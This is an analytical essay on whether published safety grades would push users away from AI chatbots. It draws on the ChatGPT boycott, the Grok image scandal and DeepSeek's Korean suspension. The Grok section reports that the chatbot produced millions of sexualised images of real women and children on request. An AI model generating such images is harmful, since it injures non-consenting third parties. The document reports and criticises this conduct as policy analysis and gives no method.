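Many people already have another assistant to turn to. In Zou's survey of American AI users, 85.7% had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77.4% had used Gemini, so at least 63% had used both (85.7 + 77.4 − 100). The 170 active users in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) had 2.83 assistants on average, and only 17.6% had one, though they were unusually keen on technology. The overlap looks smaller within a single week. According to The Decoder, about 20% of weekly ChatGPT web users also use Gemini that week.

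Most users could therefore leave without opening a new account, but they do not use their assistants equally. In Zou's survey, 58.2% named ChatGPT as their main assistant and 25.4% named Gemini. A bad grade might lead these users to move some tasks instead of leaving. Someone who learns that an assistant does badly on medical questions can ask those elsewhere and still use it for letters. That would remove much of the risk but barely change the company's user numbers, so it would put little pressure on the company.

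Subscriptions are an obstacle to leaving for only a minority of users. About two-thirds of the ChatGPT users in Zou's survey had no paid plan, and a monthly plan delays leaving by a few weeks at most. Stored memory is probably a bigger obstacle, because an assistant that knows somebody's projects and preferences gives more useful answers than a new one. Anthropic had recently added a way to import memories into Claude when many ChatGPT users were looking for a replacement in early 2026, so it is hard to tell how much the feature helped.

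Some people start using an assistant without choosing it. Google builds Gemini into Android phones and its search engine. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Gemini's share of daily users among the seven leading chatbot apps in the United States rose from about 13% in August 2025 to 25% in February 2026. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* predicts that more people will start using Gemini this way as Google replaces its older Assistant, since they can keep their habits while the product changes. These users don't make a choice like the one customers make at a restaurant door, so a grade would have to appear when the new assistant first opens.

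People also often leave chatbots for ordinary reasons. Apptopia measures churn, the share of users who stop using an app. In February 2026, churn was 25% for ChatGPT and 36% for Claude and Grok. Claude's had been 55% the previous August. Any effect of a bad grade would be hard to see against changes of that size.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

No regulator has yet graded a leading chatbot, but public controversies give a rough idea of how users respond to bad news. On 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which it said had similar limits, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to delete ChatGPT.

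The next day, American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% and one-star reviews rose 775%, according to Sensor Tower data reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Yet ChatGPT's daily users in the United States were only about 2% below the week before. They had fallen 13% on the Saturday, but use probably drops on weekends anyway because people use ChatGPT for work and school.

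The two figures are compatible because few people delete an app on a normal day. If one user in a thousand usually does, a 295% rise makes it about four in a thousand. ChatGPT's website traffic had also fallen 5.6% in December 2025, without a boycott, and then recovered (Fortune (2026)), so a 2% dip is within the normal range.

Claude gained much more in proportion because its audience was so small. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large, so if Claude had doubled its audience by drawing only on ChatGPT's users, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2% of them. Some of the gain lasted, as the share of American adults who had used Claude in the past week was 3.0%, then 4.4%, then 4.3% in three surveys by the research group Epoch AI in March and April. But Claude had been climbing the rankings since late January, and Apptopia attributes its success mostly to a better product and advertising.

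Pearl (2026) reports in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* that ChatGPT's market share kept falling, from more than 50% at the start of the year to 46.4% on 31 May. It is unclear whether the boycott caused this, because the decline began earlier. By Apptopia's measure, ChatGPT's American share had dropped from 57% to 42% in the six months to February. In June, while QuitGPT was still campaigning (Caswell, 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*), ChatGPT became the fastest app ever to reach a billion monthly users (TechSpot, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*).

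ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% above the previous year's level in March and 132% above it in April, according to AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Uninstall Rate Up 132% Year Over Year as Competition Bites*. But ChatGPT's weekly users had grown from 400 million to 900 million in about a year, a rise of 125%. If the April figure counts uninstalls and not the share of users who uninstalled, user growth alone could explain nearly all of the increase.

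The boycott had front-page coverage, a moral cause and an obvious alternative, which is more than most official findings would have. But nobody told these users that ChatGPT might harm them personally. A finding that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice could frighten people who did not care about a military contract.

### Grok's image scandal

Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, gained users during a scandal over sexualised images. In December 2025 its developer, xAI, let people edit photographs with it, and many asked it to undress real women and children. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women.

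*Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that daily downloads of the Grok app rose from about 500,000 in late December to nearly a million in early January, just as news of its sexualized images broke. *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Grok's share of the American chatbot market grew from 14% in December to 17.8% in January. An analyst told Reuters that promotion on X was probably the main cause, but people who wanted such images could also learn from the coverage where to get them.

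By 15 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people (Ofcom (2026)). It also limited some functions to paying users. Grok downloads then fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to Social Media Today. Daily users of the app held up for longer. Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* reports that they rose 56% worldwide in the first quarter. Aaj TV's *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026), citing Similarweb, reports that they fell from 13.9 million in March to 12.2 million in April. The clear losses therefore came after the company restricted the product, not when people learned what it did. Rivals were also improving in those months, and xAI was losing engineers, so the restrictions may explain only part of the decline.

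The restrictions seem to have greatly reduced the abuse without ending it. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected two million public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March. They used an AI model and human annotators to check about 50,000 in which Grok had made an image. In around 3% of these, Grok had produced a sexualised image of a real person without consent. The New York Times had put the sexualised share at 41% or more in early January. The newspaper counted any sexualised picture of a woman, while Fontana and colleagues counted only sexualised images of real people that users had requested, so the true fall is smaller than the drop from 41% to 3%.

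X also fixed the most visible place first. In early February, Reuters found that the separate Grok chatbot would still make such images when asked. The British regulator cannot investigate the chatbot for producing them because the Online Safety Act has a gap for private chats (Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*). A grade under that law would have covered only the part that X had fixed.

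X's own risk reports would not have warned anyone about Grok. European law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, but X's three reports never assessed Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One report rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item".

Official findings have come much more slowly than the fix. Ofcom opened its case on 12 January and had made no finding by 14 October, and the European Commission's investigation was still running in December. During its investigation, Ofcom discovered that some accounts without an age check could still see pornography on X. X corrected this as soon as Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside without a finding (Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026)). A registry of non-compliance would list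 none of this, although it is one of the clearest examples of a regulator making an AI-related service safer. If regulators had to make a finding in every case so that it could be listed, companies would have less to gain from a quick repair.

### DeepSeek in South Korea

DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, had about 1.2 million smartphone users in South Korea in late January 2025. On 17 February the country's privacy regulator halted new downloads, though the website still worked. The regulator acted because the company might have collected too much data and had not been open about sending it to third parties (GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*).

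Asia Business Daily's *"Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads* reports that ChatGPT's daily users in the country rose 12.5%, from 760,766 the day before the halt to 855,979 the day after it. The day before was a Sunday, so some of the gain may reflect the difference between weekend and weekday use. ChatGPT's weekly users had also grown from about 1.8 million to 2.1 million in the two weeks before the halt, when worries about DeepSeek were already in the news. Some people probably switched because of those worries, but the figures cannot separate them from people who were just discovering AI.

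DeepSeek's later decline is no better evidence. Its monthly downloads in China, where nobody had banned it, fell by more than 72% within months, and Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate* attributes the drop to quality problems and a delayed new model.

On 28 April 2025, seventy days after new downloads were halted in Korea, DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, published a Korean version and resumed downloads. It had accepted part of the regulator's recommendations (Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*). The regulator had used more than publicity, since the app could not gain new users through the app stores until it changed.

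### People who cannot move

Some users depend on a product that an employer or school chose. In Zou's survey, 11% of Claude users, 7% of ChatGPT users and 6% of Gemini users had a plan paid for by an employer or school. A pupil who reads that the school's tutoring system failed an inspection still has to do the homework on it. A worker may be free to refuse a tool but get less done without it. After Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, software developers there became 8.7% less productive in the first week, according to *Beyond Code* (2025). Some may have evaded the block with a VPN, which hides the user's location, so the loss for those who went without ChatGPT could be larger.

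People have even less control over AI systems that judge them. A job applicant does not choose the employer's screening software, and a benefits claimant does not choose the government's. They may not know that the software exists.

Other people could leave but find it painful. Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o, and when OpenAI retired it in February 2026, one of them called the retirement a future "criminal offense", Kantrowitz reported. To such a user, a bad grade may sound like an insult to a friend, and a regulator that had the product withdrawn overnight might itself cause some harm. Children form the same attachments but have less experience of being misled, and they may find an app more attractive because adults disapprove of it.

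A notice on an AI product does not help third parties who don't use it. In the conversations Fontana and colleagues examined, about 86% of the abusive requests targeted a single person, and 81% of the people depicted appeared to be women. Nearly a quarter were private individuals. They could have deleted their X accounts and still appeared in the pictures. They also had trouble getting the images removed. Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier audit by Qiwei and colleagues, which found that X removed none of the test images reported as non-consensual within three weeks but quickly removed those reported as copyright violations.

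### Buyers, app stores and insurers

Organisations can act for many of these people, as some did with DeepSeek. Many South Korean government agencies and companies blocked it on their networks or told employees not to use it for work (PBS). An employer has technical staff who can read a detailed finding, and one decision covers all its employees.

Organisations also find it harder to change products than individuals do. A company may have connected a coding agent to its software systems and set its permissions in dozens of places. A lower price can still be reason enough to switch. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that by July 2026, closed models from the four leading American laboratories accounted for only 23% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many models. Developers of small apps can evidently replace the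 underlying model when they have a reason. A safety rating could be another reason, although developers might still choose a cheap model with a poor grade if their apps' users never learn which model it is.

App stores control installation, so they could show a grade, hide a failing app from children's accounts or remove it. But they earn commission on subscriptions, and Apple did not check the privacy labels in its own store, so a regulator would probably have to require them to act. Insurers have a more direct interest, since one that covers a hospital or an employer against lawsuits could charge more if the client used a badly rated system. To set that price, it would need to know how often the product failed and how much the failures cost, which a letter grade does not show.

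Public buyers have the simplest option, a rule that no ministry or school may buy a listed product, but this would have little effect on a companion app that sells only to individuals. Intermediaries also protect themselves first. Korean employers blocked DeepSeek because they feared for their data, but they might tolerate an assistant that gave their staff poor medical advice.

### A general chatbot

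Users of a general chatbot are the most like restaurant diners, because most of them can switch and the harm falls mainly on them. The boycott gives a rough idea of how many would switch. If 2% of the invented chatbot's users moved to a rival half as risky, that would avoid 20 of its 2,000 incidents a year. The company could avoid as many by cutting the chatbot's risk by 1%.

Most of the benefit would therefore have to come from companies fixing their products. They have some reason to, since a user who already has Gemini on their phone can stop opening ChatGPT without telling anyone, and a company cannot know whether it will lose 2% or 10% of its users after a bad grade. Schools and employers would add pressure by choosing products based on the evidence. The grade would help people who use two assistants only if it rated tasks separately, such as health questions and homework.

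### A companion app used by teenagers

When users leave a companion app, things could get worse. The teenagers at greatest risk are probably the most attached and the least likely to leave. If the best-known app responded to a bad grade by shutting out minors, its record would improve, but some of those minors would move to smaller apps that no inspector had tested. Age checks do not fully solve this problem. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) explains that users can often get around them with a VPN.

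Changing the app itself would do more than publishing a grade. For instance, the app could detect signs of a crisis, bring in a human and stop urging the user to stay. The company might resist these changes, because its business may depend on long conversations. Parents are the obvious audience for a grade, but they have to know that the app is on their child's phone. App stores have records of what a child's account has installed, so they can notify the parent when a finding is published. If a store applied one standard to every companion app, teenagers would also have fewer untested apps to move to.

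### A hiring tool

Applicants can respond to a hiring tool's rating only by complaining or suing. Employers are the customers, so they would have to be the ones to switch suppliers. If a tool screens 500 applicants a year for each of 200 employers, one employer that switches to a fairer tool protects 500 people a year, and a repair by the supplier protects 100,000.

Employers may lose nothing by using a biased hiring tool, because the software saves them money and rejected candidates seldom find out why they failed. A published finding changes this mainly by creating a legal risk, since an employer that kept using the tool could no longer claim in a discrimination case that it didn't know about the bias. Lawyers, trade unions and liability insurers would read such a finding even if no applicant did. Governments could act fastest, because they are large employers and can refuse to buy a listed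 system.

Job applicants could use a finding only if the registry also named the employers that use each tool, which the European database does not require of private companies.

### An image generator

Publishing a bad grade for an image generator could increase the harm. Suppose a generator has a million users, of whom 30,000 each make abusive images of one real person a year. A regulator announces that its safeguards are weak. Of the other 970,000 users, 9% leave, while 10,000 people who hear about the weak safeguards join to make abusive images too. The company now has about 8% fewer users, so the rating appears to have worked, but the number of victims has risen from 30,000 to 40,000. If the company instead blocked nine in ten abusive requests, there would be 4,000 victims even with the newcomers. These numbers are invented, but Grok's downloads in January make an increase in victims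 plausible.

The company therefore has to do nearly all the work of stopping the abuse, and its customers will not force it to. Measures against one product may also move the abuse elsewhere. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) studied sites for sharing faked sexual images after the United States passed a law against them and the largest such site closed. Activity moved to other sites and did not appear to slow overall. But those users already knew where to look and how to make such images. An ordinary X user who could ask for one in a public reply may not go to the same trouble.

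In December 2026 the European Union began enforcing a ban on AI tools for making such images. A ban suits this case better than a grade, because no customer can reasonably want less protection for somebody else's photograph. Findings are still useful to the companies that keep a generator in business. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment providers and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it. A regulator could send its findings to app stores and payment companies immediately and publish the details once the safeguards are working, so that abusers can't use them as a guide.
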